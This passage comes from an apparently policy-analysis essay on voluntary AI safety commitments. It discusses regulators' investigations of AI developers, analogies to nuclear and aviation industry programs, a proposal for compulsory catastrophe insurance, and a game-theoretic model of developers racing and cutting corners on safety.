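US authorities have also pursued companies that signed. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight attorneys general followed in October. The eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026).

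This allegation shows how a safety promise can increase a company's legal risk. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a company that never claimed to be safe is harder to accuse of deception. Lawyers for the chemical companies had a similar worry when they read the first drafts of Responsible Care.

This scrutiny doesn't prove that signing gives companies no protection. Members of 33/50 also had more inspections than non-members, but Innes and Sam estimated that they would have had even more if they hadn't joined. OpenAI and Anthropic are prominent companies and might likewise have faced more investigations if they had made no commitments. Almost every leading US developer has signed at least one, so there is no good comparison group for testing this.

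Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed many of the incidents themselves. If investigators mainly pursue companies that admit their failures, other companies will learn to hide theirs. A legal duty to report incidents makes this less likely, because hiding one would be an offense in itself.

### Lessons from aviation and nuclear power

The chemical industry is only one possible model for AI. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, looked instead at aviation and nuclear power, where they consider industry groups key to past safety improvements. They drew on incident statistics, case histories and experts' assessments of the voluntary programs. They conclude that voluntary programs can be important in AI too, because developers have expertise and resources that governments lack. Five of their recommendations are for industry groups such as the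 Frontier Model Forum, and two are for national regulators.

Considering aviation and nuclear power but not chemicals makes the outlook for a voluntary AI safety program seem better. Both industries became much safer, so they can show how such a program might help but not how often such programs succeed. Both also had a regulator that could ground an aircraft or close a reactor. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) turned to the nuclear regulator when a utility ignored it, and no US agency has comparable power to shut down a frontier model.

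Like AI, nuclear power has few companies, and one disaster might hurt them all. But American utilities mostly served different regions, so they could share what they knew without helping a competitor, while AI companies sell to the same customers around the world. AI companies might share a description of a new kind of attack on their models, but they would be more reluctant to let a rival's engineers spend two weeks inside their laboratories, as INPO's members let engineers from other utilities do in their plants.

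### Compulsory insurance

INPO's grades mattered partly because they affected what a utility paid for insurance. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, proposes using insurance in a similar way for AI. The company did not fund the research.

The proposal addresses the problem that a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. A safety measure costing $2 billion a year would halve the risk. It would save society an average of $5 billion a year, but it would save the company only $0.5 billion, because the most the company can lose is $100 billion, so the company has no financial reason to adopt it.

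Now suppose the law requires $500 billion of insurance, and the insurer charges a premium equal to the average loss it expects. The premium is $5 billion without the measure and $2.5 billion with it. Adopting the measure saves the company $2.5 billion in premiums, which is more than the measure costs.

Insurance can also make companies less careful, since someone else pays for their accidents. An insurer can counter this by inspecting its customers and charging risky ones more or refusing to cover them. But Trout notes that insurers have sometimes charged too little to win business, or encouraged superficial safety measures. He therefore recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophes, with one specialized insurer covering the few leading developers. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, owned by the companies it insures. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer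 that it alone owns, because the developer would then still bear the risk.

A mutual insurer would give each developer a direct financial interest in its rivals' safety, since they would all pay for one company's disaster. The hardest part is setting the premium, because there are no past claims from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. A premium that is far too low would reward carelessness. The insurer would also need enough money to pay claims. Six companies worth $100 billion each could not cover a $1 trillion loss even if they pooled everything they owned, so some of the risk would remain with the public.

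### Penalties only for companies that promise

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) ask whether a government should punish every developer that takes risks or only those that promised to be safe. They model a race between two developers. A developer that skips safety work moves faster, but if it wins, a disaster may destroy its winnings.

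The main result needs only a few numbers. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a developer that cuts corners moves 1.5 times as fast. Finishing sooner raises the value of the prize to 150. If both developers behave the same way, they tie and share it. If only one cuts corners, it wins everything unless disaster strikes, and the safe one gets nothing. Leaving out the small costs and earnings along the way, the average payoffs are:

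| Chance of disaster after cutting corners | Each developer, if both are safe | Each developer, if both cut corners | A developer that alone cuts corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 |
| 50% | 50 | 37.5 | 75 |
| 80% | 50 | 15 | 30 |

With this speed advantage, private and shared interests conflict when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. At 50%, for example, each developer does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, although both would prefer the outcome in which both are safe. At 20%, both are better off taking the risk. At 80%, neither gains by cutting corners if the other is safe.

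In the voluntary scheme, the two developers can agree to be safe, and a developer that breaks the agreement loses speed as a penalty. A developer that refuses to sign faces no penalty, but refusing brings no head start, because a rival that was willing to sign will then cut corners too. At a 50% risk, a developer that refuses gets an average payoff of 37.5, while one that signs and complies gets 50.

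Han and colleagues simulated 100 developers that tended to copy whichever strategy was doing best. Honest risk-takers dominated when the danger was low, and safe developers when it was higher. Punishing all risk-taking did worse than the voluntary scheme in some conditions. Effective penalties discouraged risks that were worth taking in the model, while weak ones left too much risk-taking where safety was better for both. The voluntary scheme avoided discouraging worthwhile risks without requiring a regulator to know how dangerous the technology was.

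Whether the penalty worked depended on how much it slowed the punisher as well as the cheat. In one version, the developer that kept its word imposed the penalty and lost speed by doing so. If the cheat's speed fell from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, the punisher still won the race. If punishing took all of the punisher's speed, the cheat stayed ahead, and some cheats survived in the population. When an outside institution imposed the penalty instead, the developer that kept its word lost no speed. Trade associations resemble the first version, because their members bear much of the burden when they expel one of their own.

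The result depends on two favorable assumptions. The first is that others always notice when a developer breaks its promise, which is far from true of AI companies' internal safety work. The second, more serious, is that a disaster harms only the developers. At a 20% risk, two developers that cut corners win a total of 120 on average, compared with 100 if both are safe. This gain of 20 disappears if a disaster would also do more than 100 worth of harm to the public. For a catastrophe that could do far more harm than the prize is worth, punishing all risk-taking would no longer be over-regulation, and the freedom to refuse would become a loophole.

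The model more strongly supports a narrower point, that a voluntary promise needs a penalty behind it. The Accord has no penalty. SB 53 comes closer, because it penalizes a company for breaking its own published framework. Large developers can't refuse to publish one, but they can get some of the benefit of refusing by writing a framework that requires very little of them.
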